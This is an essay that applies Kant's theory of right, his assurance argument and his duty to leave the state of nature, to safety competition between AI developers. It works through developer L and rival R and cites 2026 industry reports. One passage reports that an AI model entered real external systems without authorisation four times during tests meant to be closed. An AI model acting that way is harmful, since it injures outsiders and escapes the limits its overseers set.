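# Kant on missing assurance and the duty to establish law, applied to competition between AI developers

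## Kant's theory of right and the competition between AI developers

The *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, is the main political work of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). In it, Kant asks which limits people may force one another to observe and what could make such force legitimate. He holds that when people have no laws or courts in common, nobody has to leave another's possessions alone without some assurance of the same treatment, and that those who cannot avoid each other must establish law between them.

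The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are in a similar position, at least on the surface. Several of their leaders say the industry should slow down, but each company faces rivals who have made no enforceable promise to do so. Kant did not discuss rival firms, so any account of what his argument would require of such a company goes beyond his text.

Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German edition of his works. For example, "6:230" means volume 6, page 230, which is in the *Doctrine of Right*. Volume 4 contains the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* and volume 8 the shorter political essays. Modern translations usually print these numbers in the margin. W. Hastie's older translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, titled *The Science of Right*, has lettered sections instead.

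### Right and virtue

Right (*Recht*, a German word that also covers "law" and "justice") is Kant's term for the part of morality that concerns outward conduct between persons and that others may enforce by coercion. He sets three conditions for it (6:230). First, right covers only conduct that can affect other people, so it excludes duties a person owes purely to himself. Second, it concerns what people choose to do, not what they merely wish for, so refusing a favour can disappoint a person without wronging them. Third, it concerns the form of a dealing, not what each party hopes to gain. Kant's example in *The Science of Right* is a purchase of goods for business, where the question of right is whether both sides agreed freely, not whether the buyer makes a profit.

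Virtue concerns motives and ends, and nobody can demand as a matter of right that a person care about the freedom of others. Kant writes that a person may be indifferent to it, or even wish in his heart to infringe it, so long as he does not do so. Similarly, a creditor's right entitles him to make the debtor pay, however the debtor feels about paying. Coercion can produce a payment but not a good motive. Many duties of virtue also leave latitude. Someone with a duty to help others still has to decide whom to help and how much, so an enforcer would have no definite act to compel.

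Philosophers disagree about how closely right and ethics are related. The abstract of *Kant on Strict Right* treats them as two parts of a single morality, of which only right authorises coercion. In *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals*, Marcus Willaschek argues that right is not part of morality if morality is defined by the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral rule, which tells us to act only on a principle that we could also will as a universal law. The dispute matters less here than one might expect, because both sides accept that right is connected with coercion, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to derive a developer's duties directly from the categorical imperative.

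Applying the division to companies gives slightly uncomfortable results. A developer that tests its models only because it fears a fine has done everything that right requires. If a developer's model breaks into a stranger's computers, the developer may have failed in a duty of right even if its staff care deeply about safety.

### The universal principle of right and its link to coercion

Kant judges outward conduct by the universal principle of right (6:230). In the translation used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, an action is right when it "can coexist with everyone’s freedom in accordance with a universal law". A universal law here is a rule that holds for everyone alike. People may walk across a public square, since one rule can give everyone that liberty, but they may not lock a stranger in a room, since no rule could let everyone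 do this and leave everyone free.

Kant deliberately leaves welfare out of the test. People disagree about what makes them happy, and a ruler who imposes one idea of happiness treats adults as children (8:290–91). So an argument of right against releasing a dangerous AI model has to show that the release is incompatible with other people's freedom, and adding up benefits and harms is not enough. Incompatibility with freedom is harder to show for a risk than for an injury that has already happened, and the universal principle alone does not determine how large a risk must be before imposing it counts as a wrong.

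Kant links right to coercion a page later (6:231). He argues that a wrong hinders freedom under universal law, and that coercion hinders freedom too. But resisting something that blocks an effect helps to bring the effect about. Coercion that blocks a wrong therefore hinders a hindrance to freedom, and so it is consistent with freedom under universal law. Breaking down the door of the locked room restricts the jailer, but it only takes from him a power that he could not rightfully have. Kant concludes that every right contains an authorisation to compel whoever violates it. This authorisation is part of the right itself, not a separate permission acquired afterwards. In the next section he describes strict right as the possibility of a "universal reciprocal compulsion" in harmony with everyone's freedom, and compares it to the equality of action and reaction in physics.

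"Reciprocal" here means that anyone who claims the power to hold others to a rule can be held to the same rule. The argument so far does not settle who should enforce the rule, or what happens where no court exists.

Kant recognizes that courts cannot always enforce a right or punish a wrong. A servant who receives a year's wages in coin that has lost its value has a fair complaint, but no judge has a definite basis for deciding how much more the employer owes. Kant also describes a shipwrecked man who pushes someone else off a plank to save his own life. Criminal law has no use for a penalty here, because the uncertain threat of a later execution could not deter a man who faces certain drowning. Kant still refuses to call the act lawful: "there cannot be a necessity that could make what is wrong lawful". Whether a developer had a right to go ahead is likewise a separate question from whether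 anyone could punish it for doing so, but people easily confuse the two when they discuss competitive pressure.

### Innate and acquired right

Kant recognises only one innate right, which each person has simply as a human being, without having to do anything to acquire it (6:237). It is the right to be independent of constraint by another's choice, as far as this independence can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. For Kant, this right already includes being one's own master, counting as blameless until one does something that affects others' rights, and innate equality, which means that others may not bind a person to more than that person could bind them to in return.

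Innate right also includes a freedom to tell people things, which Kant extends to making promises, even dishonest ones, because it is up to the listeners whether they believe them. An untruth violates right in the strict sense only when it directly infringes someone's right, as when a person falsely alleges a contract to deprive another of what is his. Dishonesty remains a moral matter, but if Kant is correct, a chief executive who publicly favours slowing down does not thereby give rivals a claim they could enforce.

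Acquired rights, by contrast, come from acts, such as taking possession of a thing or making a contract. They include a developer's rights to its buildings and chips and its rights under agreements with customers. Kant holds that acquired rights stay provisional, meaning real but not yet conclusive, until public law exists. Innate right, which nobody has to acquire, covers the bodies and liberty of the people whom a model might harm. A developer's lead over its competitors seems to fall under neither kind of right. A rival that builds a better model by its own means has taken nothing that belonged to the leader, however much the leader loses.

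Kant classifies the duties of right using three formulas from the Roman jurist Ulpian. The first requires people to maintain their own worth in relation to others and not to make themselves a mere means. The second, "do wrong to no one", applies even if a person must give up all dealings with others to obey it. The third requires people who cannot avoid one another to enter a society in which what belongs to each person can be secured against everyone else.

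### The competition in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. On September 29, 2026, five of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House together with the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Because nobody may enforce the accord, it is closer to what Kant calls virtue than to what he calls right. Chinese developers did not sign it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12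 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, says AI developers are racing for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a human mind can), AI that improves itself, talented staff, the best models and the best test scores. They also compete for capital. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. The companies have also committed to enormous spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. He writes that Anthropic also claims it will lose to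 its rivals unless it manages to use its AI to improve successor models.

AI companies' market positions change quickly. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026), reported that OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's in 2025 and that Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. The same article explains why a company would hesitate to slow down alone. If it postponed a release by three months for fuller safety checks and a competitor launched its next model a week later, software developers would move to the competitor's tools, business customers would leave and investors would lose confidence.

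This case is hypothetical, but some evidence suggests that the pressure is real. In September the leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, "even at a cost", as Berkowitz put it in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* found that the pledges had unsettled some of the companies' clients. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that plaintiffs then brought an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown, harming paying subscribers. A developer may therefore lose ground if it slows down alone and be sued if it appears to coordinate a slowdown with the others.

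Companies do sometimes accept the disadvantage of slowing down. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would take no unilateral step to pace its work except admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's protection against theft and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

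Caution can also benefit a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that responsible practices have helped Anthropic recruit, and that competitors became interested in those practices after candidates cited them as a reason for turning down jobs. He also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead. He has a stake in both claims, and how much the company has lost remains unclear.

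Much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders. 华尔街见闻 reported that Anthropic's model Claude entered real external systems four times without authorisation during security tests that were meant to be closed, and that the company widened its search for similar cases to nearly 500 million records. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the same document offers little to people who are not investors but would live with the consequences.

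### Developer L and rival R

A simplified case helps show what Kant's argument implies. Developer L has a new model almost ready. It could delay release by three months to finish its safety tests, which might or might not find a serious fault. Rival R is working on a comparable model and has promised nothing. No law requires either company to wait. If L waits and R does not, L may lose most or all of its lead, given how close together the real companies are. If L releases a faulty model, members of the public would bear much of the harm, and most of them have no contract with L and no say in its decision.

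Real developers have to take some position on this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's safety commitments, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

A reader could draw three different answers to L's problem from Kant. The first is that L may go ahead, because R offers no assurance of restraint and so L owes none either. The second is that L owes just as much restraint as before, because it owes caution to the public whatever R does. The third is that L's main duty is to help build enforceable rules that bind both companies. This third answer leaves open what L should do with its model in the meantime, so it is compatible with either of the others.

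## Why Kant holds that forbearance is not owed without assurance

The case for letting developer L go ahead rests on a passage in §42 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:307), where Kant writes that nobody has to refrain from interfering with another's possessions unless the other guarantees the same restraint in return, and that nobody needs to suffer a loss before asking for the guarantee. Kant bases this on an argument about ownership, most of which he gives earlier, in §8. That argument limits what the passage can justify, though read alone the passage seems to permit taking whatever a neighbour leaves unguarded.

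### Holding a thing and owning it

Kant distinguishes between holding a thing and owning it (§§4–6). A man who wrenches an apple out of a woman's hand interferes with her body, so he violates her innate right whether or not the apple is hers. If she has put it down and walked away, he can take it without touching her, and he wrongs her only if it is still hers in her absence. Kant sets out to explain ownership in this sense. It extends beyond physical things, because his list of external objects also includes what another person has promised to do, and the status of a spouse, child or servant as a member of one's household.

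Kant postulates in §2 that it must be possible to own things. A rule against ever owning usable things would deprive people of means of action, even though their use of those things need not conflict with anyone's freedom. Wolff (2011) explains that people act in space and time, so almost anything a person wants to do requires some part of the physical world, and one person's use of that part tends to exclude others. A being that only contemplated logic would need no property, because its use of a logical law would leave the law free for everyone else.

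### The argument in steps

Kant's reasoning in §8 is very compressed. Together with §§9, 14, 15 and 42, it goes roughly like this:

1. To claim a thing as one's own is to declare that everyone else must leave it alone, even when the owner is away. Nobody had this obligation before the claim (§8, 6:255).
2. The claim appeals to a universal rule. Whoever makes it therefore admits that he must likewise leave alone what belongs to others (§8).
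3. One person's will cannot put such a rule into force. If his choice alone could create obligations for everyone, the others would be subject to him, which is incompatible with freedom under universal laws (§8). Kant adds in §14 that two private wills together cannot do it either.
4. A person who had to respect another's possessions while his own lay open to the other would be restricting himself to suit the other's choice, and not under a rule common to both.
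5. So nobody has to leave another's external things alone until everyone else assures him of the same restraint (§8, 6:255–256; §42, 6:307).
6. Only a common will that binds everyone and has power behind it can give this assurance. People who live under public laws backed by such power are in a civil, or lawful, condition (§8, 6:256).
7. Since ownership must be possible, a person may compel anyone with whom he has a dispute over possessions to enter a lawful condition with him (§8, 6:256).
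8. Until they do so, people can possess external things only provisionally (§9, 6:256–257; §15, 6:264).

Kant says in §8 that the guarantee needs no special legal act, because mutual obligation is already part of the idea of a universal rule. If so, it is hard to see why anyone would still lack assurance. A plausible answer is that the rule settles what people would owe one another, but only a public power lets them rely on one another to do it.

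The obligation depends on what other people do. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) argues that duties of right correspond to claims that one person can enforce against another, and that nobody has standing to enforce a claim that would exist only if a system of mutual restraint were already in place. Ripstein notes that Bernard Williams and Isaiah Berlin both took Kant to hold that people must do what would be right in ideal circumstances, whatever their actual circumstances. His argument rules out that reading for duties of right. He also says that virtue may give someone reasons to respect a neighbour's claims when right does not. Kant's conclusion therefore leaves open whether taking the neighbour's things would be decent.

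Wolff points out that if a person may force others into a lawful condition, they may equally force him into one.

### Rightful honour

Kant does not explicitly say in §8 that one-sided forbearance would subordinate the person who forbears. Ripstein derives this step from the first of Ulpian's duties, which Kant calls rightful honour and which forbids making oneself a mere means for others (6:236). In Ripstein's view, without assurance this duty conflicts with the duty to wrong nobody, which requires a person to keep off other people's things. If he keeps off theirs while they remain free to use his, he puts his own means of action at their disposal. Entering a lawful condition lets him fulfil both duties, because he can then respect others' property under a rule that also protects his own.

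Ripstein imagines a man with guard dogs and weapons whose neighbour has neither. The armed man can take the neighbour's goods without fear of losing his own. It may be prudent for the neighbour to give in, but then what he keeps depends on the armed man's strength and wishes. Ripstein accepts that a sympathetic neighbour might forgive the thefts, but nobody has to be so forgiving, or to assume that others are. The argument applies even if nobody steals. Waiting to see how the other side behaves, and retaliating only if it turns hostile, may be a sensible strategy, but it doesn't determine what people are entitled to do.

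It is less clear whether honour makes one-sided restraint wrong or merely optional. Ripstein says that people may choose to serve another's purposes, but also that a person has a duty of right not to let others treat her as a mere means. Kant's wording in §42 suggests that restraint is optional, since he denies an obligation to abstain but does not forbid abstaining. Ripstein's comment on servility also suggests this. He describes the vice as a *general* failure to stand on one's rights, so someone who leaves a neighbour's apples alone out of kindness is not servile.

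### Two farmers and a field

Suppose that Anna and Bernd settle in a valley that has no laws or courts. Anna fences and ploughs a field, and Bernd plants an orchard across the stream. Kant holds that the ploughing does not make the field Anna's, because labour is only one sign that a person has taken possession of land, and many other signs take less effort (§15).

While Anna is standing in the field, Bernd may not drag her off it, because that would wrong her person whoever owned the land. Then she leaves for a week, and Bernd considers grazing his cattle there. Anna has given him no assurance that she will leave his apples alone. If he had to keep his cattle out anyway, Anna could use both the field and the orchard, and Bernd would have only as many apples as she chose to leave him. Kant concludes that Bernd does not owe it to Anna to keep the cattle out. Nor does Anna owe it to Bernd to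 leave his apples alone. If both are content to go on like this, neither can complain of the other's raids, although Kant thinks both do a serious wrong by choosing to stay in this condition.

If Anna has never taken an apple, that is evidence about her character, but Bernd still has no obligation to risk his orchard on it.

Now suppose Anna asks Bernd to join her and the other settlers in setting up a court with power over all of them, and offers to accept its ruling on her own field. Bernd refuses because he has more sons to fight for him. He and Anna are no longer in the same position. On Ripstein's account, Bernd wrongs Anna by resisting, since a lawful condition would secure his rights as well as hers.

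### What survives as provisional right

Kant holds that people can have possessions before there is a state, in expectation of one. He calls this provisional acquisition "real acquisition" (§15). He needs it because without it people would have no duties concerning property, and so no obligation to leave the state of nature (§44).

The difference between Anna and Bernd comes from §9. Kant imagines everyone else ordering a possessor to give up a thing. Their demand has no more authority than his claim, because many private wills do not add up to a public one. But the possessor has an advantage if he is ready to enter a lawful condition, since his possession is then compatible with establishing one. He may therefore resist people who refuse to join him and who would disturb his possession. In §16 Kant goes further and writes that provisional acquisition has all the effect of a guaranteed one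 as long as others oppose a lawful condition.

How much force Anna may use is a harder question. Ripstein thinks that a provisional right allows force only while the possessor physically holds the thing, when interfering with it also means interfering with her person. Anna could then keep Bernd out while she was in the field, but could not force him off if he moved in while she was away. Kant seems to allow more at the end of §9, where he lets the possessor exclude someone who refuses law from all use of the thing. This is difficult to reconcile with §42 unless Anna's readiness to accept a court already makes some difference to her right. On either interpretation, Bernd is at fault for refusing the court, so he cannot treat the missing assurance as a misfortune that releases him from forbearance.

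Being ready to live under law does not excuse everything, however. In §15, Kant asks whether settlers who choose to live near peoples with no prospect of civil union may force them into one, or obtain their land by deceptive purchase. Some argued that this would bring civilisation to regions that would otherwise stay empty. Kant calls this argument a "flimsy veil of injustice" and rejects it because it makes a good end justify any means.

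Scholars disagree about how strong provisional rights are. Vujeva, in *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will*, describes a reading on which people can fully acquire property in the state of nature and the state should merely approve and protect it. On the rival reading, claiming property before there is public law wrongs others. Varden (2024), in *Kant on Property*, calls the two traditions "libertarian" and "liberal republican". Neither fits the text easily. If Anna's claim were already complete, Kant would have no reason to say that her will alone cannot bind Bernd. If it wronged Bernd, it would be strange for Kant to let her defend it. A middle position is that her claim wrongs nobody, but she makes it in anticipation of a condition in which its validity no longer depends on her say-so.

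Stone and Hasan, in *What Is Provisional Right?*, argue that a provisional right is an ordinary right, not a weaker kind, and that the defect lies in acquiring it without public authorisation. *Kant on Permissive Law* addresses how Kant can permit such acquisition at all. It treats the postulate of §2 as an exception to a prohibition, though not one that permits wrongful acts, whereas the legal philosopher Joachim Hruschka takes the postulate to give people a legal power to acquire things. *Kant's Provisionality Thesis* (2019) argues that in a world like ours acquired rights stay provisional even after people have founded a state, but that this has only modest practical consequences.

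### The comparison with Hobbes

Thomas Hobbes reached a similar conclusion in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 14 he says that people should give up their natural right to everything if others are willing to do the same, and that a man who gave it up alone would make himself prey. In chapter 15 he adds that the laws of nature always oblige people to want those laws followed, but oblige people to follow them only when they can do so safely.

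Hobbes justifies the release from forbearance by self-preservation, so it depends on danger, whereas Kant's reason applies even without danger. The man with guard dogs has little to fear from his neighbour, but on Kant's argument he too owes no forbearance until the neighbour can assure him of the same. Kant also denies, in the shipwreck case, that a threat to one's life can make a wrong act lawful.

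Ripstein uses contracts to contrast Kant with Hobbes. Hobbes worries that if one party performs first, the other may take the benefit and do nothing. This strategic problem would shrink if the parties had good reason to trust each other. For Kant, the problem is that nobody may unilaterally compel another person to serve his purposes, and this remains true even when the parties trust each other.

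### What is wrong with the state of nature

Missing assurance is one of three defects that Ripstein finds in the state of nature. Another is that people cannot acquire property on their own authority. Anna's fencing the field would oblige Bernd to keep off it, but her choice alone has no authority to impose that obligation. She needs authorisation from what Kant calls an omnilateral will, the united will of everyone, including Bernd. The third defect is that rights are indeterminate. Even if Anna and Bernd agree on the rules of property, they may disagree in good faith about where her field ends, and neither has to accept the other's judgment. In Ripstein's reconstruction, a legislature authorises acquisition, an executive enforces rights and courts settle disputes about how the rules apply.

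Each defect would remain even if people solved the others. Everyone in the valley might know exactly who owned what and still have no assurance. Police and judges with no legislation to apply would impose their own choices. Two farmers with equally fierce dogs might leave each other's property alone for decades, but neither would have authority over the other, and they could settle a boundary dispute only if one of them gave in.

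Ripstein's account of enforcement does not require a state that prevents every theft. If Bernd takes Anna's pen, the pen is still hers, and if he destroys it, she has a right to a replacement or its cost. A public power that reliably enforces such remedies assures her that her right will survive a violation. It also removes most of the incentive to violate rights, because the wrongdoer can expect to give back whatever he gained. Ripstein regards this deterrent effect as secondary.

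Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka give human nature a larger role. According to Ripstein, their 2008 article on Kant's state of nature relates the argument to "radical evil", Kant's term for a human propensity to put self-interest before morality. Kant's wording in §42 offers some support for this. He quotes a Latin maxim that everyone is presumed bad until he gives security to the contrary, and he says that each person can see in himself the human inclination to play the master over others. Ripstein replies that Kant needs no such premise, and that the lectures Byrd and Hruschka cite do not represent Kant's considered view because in them he claims that people who could count on one another's justice would not need a state.

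Section 44 supports Ripstein's reading. Kant denies there that the need for public law comes from any experience of human violence. He says that people would not be safe from one another however well-disposed they were, because each would still follow his own view of what is right. So the remarks in §42 about mastery are better read as explaining why nobody has to wait for proof of hostility. If wickedness were the whole problem, people who proved trustworthy would need less law, but on Ripstein's reading they need it as much as anyone.

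### Simmons's Lockean objection

John Locke held that people have natural property rights, which others must respect even before any state exists. A. John Simmons defends a view of this kind. If Simmons is right, Bernd must keep his cattle out of Anna's field even if she offers him no assurance, and Kant is wrong that Bernd owes no forbearance without it.

Simmons challenges the premise that one person cannot impose new obligations on everyone else. In a passage that Ripstein quotes, he argues that people impose such obligations all the time. A woman who makes a will obliges others to respect its terms. Players who occupy a public tennis court oblige others not to interfere with their game, and an inventor who registers a patent restricts all her competitors. Someone may buy a rare stamp that other collectors were saving up for, or lead a group of children along a trail where others walk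 for solitude. Simmons sees little difference between these acts and the first appropriation of unowned goods.

Ripstein replies that wills, public tennis courts and patents all presuppose public institutions, so they cannot show what a person could do without such institutions. An inventor who "registered" her invention with a friend would restrict nobody. The stamp and trail examples involve no new obligations. The other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone when the previous owner had it, and the disappointed walkers have lost some peace and quiet but may still use the trail. Fencing unowned land does impose a new obligation, because Bernd could walk across it yesterday and must now stay off even when Anna is away.

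This answers the examples, but a Lockean could say that Anna's will does not create the obligation. Perhaps a natural rule already requires everyone to respect the first occupant, and Anna's fence merely makes the rule apply to this field, much as the duty not to push people applies to whatever spot she is standing on. Locke's own condition, that appropriators must leave "enough and as good" for others, limits how heavy the new obligation is but, as Ripstein points out, does not explain why anyone has it.

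Ripstein has two further arguments against a natural rule of this kind. First, nature does not make the rule specific enough, since people can take control of land in conflicting ways and somebody has to choose which ones count. Second, if Anna may use force to protect her claim while Bernd may rightfully resist her force as one-sided, their powers do not form a consistent system of rights. The second argument works only if Bernd may in fact resist, which a Lockean denies. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rule of property can bind people before anyone has public authority to specify and enforce it. Kant's position is strongest where the boundaries of a claim are unclear, and weaker where they are obvious, as with an animal that a hunter has already caught.

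### Possessions or persons

Most of the evidence suggests that missing assurance suspends only duties about possessions, not the duty to refrain from harming other people's bodies and liberty. Kant writes in §8 about external things, and in §42 about interference with possessions. In §6 he treats wrenching an apple out of someone's hand as an offence against her freedom itself, which requires no theory of ownership to explain. The argument also does not obviously apply to bodies, because nobody acquires her body by a unilateral act that gives others a new obligation, and she cannot be separated from it as she can from her possessions. Ripstein concludes that the assurance argument covers only acquired rights. These include contracts as well as property, so a promise of mutual protection or non-aggression is also unenforceable in the state of nature.

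Yet Kant says in the same section that people who intend to remain in lawless freedom do one another no wrong at all, even when they wage war. War involves killing as well as theft. In a note to the passage, he writes that an enemy who takes a besieged fortress and maltreats the garrison, contrary to the terms of surrender, cannot complain if he later receives the same treatment. The surrender terms are a contract and so belong to acquired right, but the maltreatment is bodily. Section 44 also concerns safety from violence in general.

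In *Freedom, property rights and the state*, Vujeva suggests why the text looks uneven. He argues that Kant thinks people need a state to protect their innate right as well as their property. In Vujeva's view, Kant argues from property because arguing from innate right alone might make leaving the state of nature only prudent, and Kant wants it to be a moral duty.

Ripstein also accepts that innate right is insecure without law, but he does not call it provisional. In a state of nature each person judges for herself whether she is under attack, and she may "shoot first and ask questions later". Two people can therefore fight, each honestly believing that she is defending herself, and no court can find that one of them was the aggressor. A victim also has no enforceable claim to damages, since damages are money or goods to which somebody would need conclusive title. These gaps are serious,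 but none of them gives anyone a right to attack a person who does not even appear to threaten her.

The war passage can be read the same way. Kant is discussing which complaints hostile parties can make against each other when both intend to remain without law. He does not call their acts lawful, and in the note about the garrison he calls such acts wrong in the highest degree because they destroy the very idea of right. A bystander who has attacked nobody has not chosen to remain without law, and so can still complain if injured. The narrower scope therefore seems better supported. On that reading, a rival's failure to give assurance could release an AI developer from respecting the rival's possessions, but not from its duty to avoid injuring the public.

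## Kant's duty to leave the state of nature

Kant opens §42 by commanding people who cannot avoid living side by side to leave the state of nature and enter a lawful condition together (6:307). He calls this command the postulate of public right. The same section releases people from one-sided forbearance, but the release is part of his explanation of the command, so anyone who cites the release alone leaves out the duty Kant meant it to support.

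In §41 Kant defines the state of nature by the absence of distributive justice, by which he means a public court that can decide what belongs to whom in a particular case. He corrects the jurist Gottfried Achenwall, who had contrasted the state of nature with social life, by pointing out that people without a court can still marry, run households and form other associations. Nobody has a duty to join any of these, but everyone who may come into relations of right with others, even involuntarily, ought to enter a lawful condition. Kant adds that people owe one another the same duties in a lawful condition as before, but now have common, public laws.

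### From the concept of right to the duty

Kant says that the ground of the postulate follows analytically from the concept of right, as opposed to violence. That is, one only has to work out what the concept already contains. He does not write out all the steps, but the introduction to the *Doctrine of Right* and §44 suggest something like this:

1. Right governs people whose actions can affect one another (6:230).
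2. Every right includes an authorisation to coerce, but only under a rule that holds for everyone alike (6:231).
3. Without public law, each person judges his own rights and enforces them with whatever strength he has.
4. What anyone keeps then depends on other people's opinions and strength. However sensible those opinions are, this is coercion by private choice and not under a common rule.
5. So people who affect one another without public law cannot fully have the rights they claim.
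6. They could solve the problem by keeping out of one another's way. If they cannot do that, they need a common legislator, court and enforcer.
7. They must therefore submit to these together, and since this is a duty of right, each may compel the others to do so.

The last step needs a further premise, that people may not give up rights altogether. Without it, someone could accept that rights are impossible without law and conclude that people should do without rights. Kant acknowledges this in §44, where he says that people must accept the principle of leaving the state of nature unless they want to renounce right altogether. He presumably thinks nobody may do so because each person has an innate right and a duty not to become a mere means for others. This premise is reasonable, but the argument is then analytic only for people who already accept that they have rights and must respect those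 of others, so it would not persuade a thorough sceptic. Ripstein thinks that people who deny basic principles of right need restraint more than argument, since nobody can have a right to be bound only by laws he agrees with.

### Why the duty does not rest on consent or advantage

Kant uses the language of the social contract in §47, where he describes an original contract by which all the people give up their external freedom and immediately take it back as members of a commonwealth. He treats this contract as an idea that helps us conceive how a constitution could be rightful, and he does not claim that anyone ever signed it. On his account, citizens give up their "wild lawless freedom" entirely and regain their freedom undiminished under laws, rather than trading away part of it for some benefit.

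Ripstein explains why an actual contract would not be enough. Suppose the first settlers in a valley agreed to set up a court. Their agreement would bind their descendants only if the settlers already had authority over them, and that authority is what the agreement was supposed to explain. An imaginary contract would not be enough either, because nobody may force a person to do something merely because he would have agreed to it.

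Basing the duty on advantage has the same weakness. If a court would make the farmer Bernd richer, he has a reason to accept it, but that does not give his neighbour Anna a right to force it on him. Bernd may also do better without a court, because he has more sons to fight for him. A duty based on advantage would then excuse him, although Kant's does not.

Varden, in *Leaving the State of Nature*, describes Locke as holding that people enter political society by consent, and that a person who stays out is imprudent but not unjust. For Kant that person does wrong, because if the duty to enter political society depended on his consent, he could keep his neighbours subject to his choice merely by refusing.

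### Honest people who disagree

Kant holds in §44 that even well-disposed people need public law (6:312). He calls the state of nature a condition *without* justice, though not necessarily one full of injustice, because nobody has the authority to settle disputes about rights.

Kant's most helpful examples come earlier, in §§36–40, where he compares the judgments of private reason with those of a court. A man caught in the rain goes into a house and borrows a cloak, without discussing with the owner who would bear the risk of losing it. Someone then steals it from him. Kant thinks that by private reason the borrower bears the loss, because nobody would presume that a person who lends a cloak for free also offers to insure it. But a court has to go by what is certain in the contract, not by presumptions about what people had in mind, so it leaves the loss with the owner. Kant regards both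 answers as correct from their own standpoints, so the borrower and the owner could disagree without either being dishonest.

Kant also considers a man who buys a horse at a public market and later learns that the seller had no right to it. The buyer could have investigated the seller's title, but then he would have had to investigate the previous seller's too, and so on without end. Kant concludes that private exchange can never give anyone an absolutely certain title. A court solves this by ruling that if the buyer observed the legal conditions of sale, the horse is his, and the original owner has a claim against the seller.

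Varden gives a simpler case. Two experienced fishers reach a mountain lake at the same moment and both want the same spot. In her view, there is no single correct answer about who should have it, yet they need an authoritative one. Arriving first would matter but would not be enough to establish an enforceable fishing right.

Decent people often settle such disputes by giving way, but then no common rule has decided the matter. Ripstein makes a related argument about injuries, that we owe others the care a reasonable person would take, not merely our best effort, because otherwise one person's safety would depend on another's abilities and judgment.

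Applying this to AI developers is an inference from Kant and Ripstein, though it seems a fairly direct one. Developer L may sincerely believe that its safety tests are adequate. But if L alone sets the standard, the public's safety depends on L's judgment, and rival R may just as sincerely set a lower standard.

### Varden on why justice needs public authority

Varden (2008), in *Kant's Non-Voluntarist Conception of Political Obligations*, concludes from arguments of this kind that civil society is part of what makes relations between people rightful, and not primarily a remedy for vice, bias or thoughtlessness. On her view, people would need it even if nobody gave in to temptation.

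Varden (2010), in *Kant's Non-Absolutist Conception of Political Legitimacy*, identifies two of the defects Ripstein finds, missing assurance and indeterminate rights, and argues that any private remedy would subject people to somebody's private choice. She says that even mutual agreement fails, because two people who agree on a boundary still depend on each other to keep honouring it. In her view, only an authority that represents the will of each person, and of no one in particular, can remove that dependence.

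Varden argues that a legitimate state needs legislative, executive and judicial powers, public institutions governing such matters as land and finance, unconditional relief for the poor, and representative government. Many rulers who keep the peace would not meet these requirements. On her account, two settlers who submit to a warlord have not done what the postulate requires, even if the fighting stops. Some of the required institutions go beyond anything the settlers could have demanded of each other as private individuals.

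One objection is that so demanding a standard leaves the subjects of many actual states in a state of nature. Varden has since raised a version of this objection against her own earlier work. She and Ripstein had both argued that the Nazi regime created no political obligations, because it was a barbaric condition and so a state of nature. But Kant allows no rightful punishment in a state of nature, so it is unclear what authority countries had when they later punished people who had taken part in such regimes. Both philosophers think the countries were right to punish them.

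Varden now thinks the choice between state of nature and civil society is a false one for real societies. Kant distinguishes four political conditions by how they combine law, freedom and *Gewalt*, which Varden translates as "violence". Anarchy has law and freedom without violence, despotism has law and violence without freedom, barbarism has only violence, and a republic has all three. Varden treats these as ideas that no society matches perfectly, so a country founded on principles of freedom can still contain pockets of the other conditions. In *Kant on Political Obligations*, Varden (2025) credits women and minority scholars with transforming the field by studying people whose lives are marked by serious and systemic oppression.

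This revision makes her thesis less simple, but it leaves the argument about private choice intact. It also suggests that people living under a state could still have a duty to bring some of their dealings under law.

How the authority begins is a harder problem. If Anna forces Bernd to accept a court, she relies on her own judgment that this court is fit to bind him, and law is supposed to end such one-sided choices. Ripstein's point that a lawful condition secures Bernd's rights too may justify making him enter *some* lawful condition, but it does not show that Anna may choose the judge. Kant says in §46 that laws are certain to wrong nobody only if everyone decides the same thing for everyone, so Bernd would need an equal part in making them.

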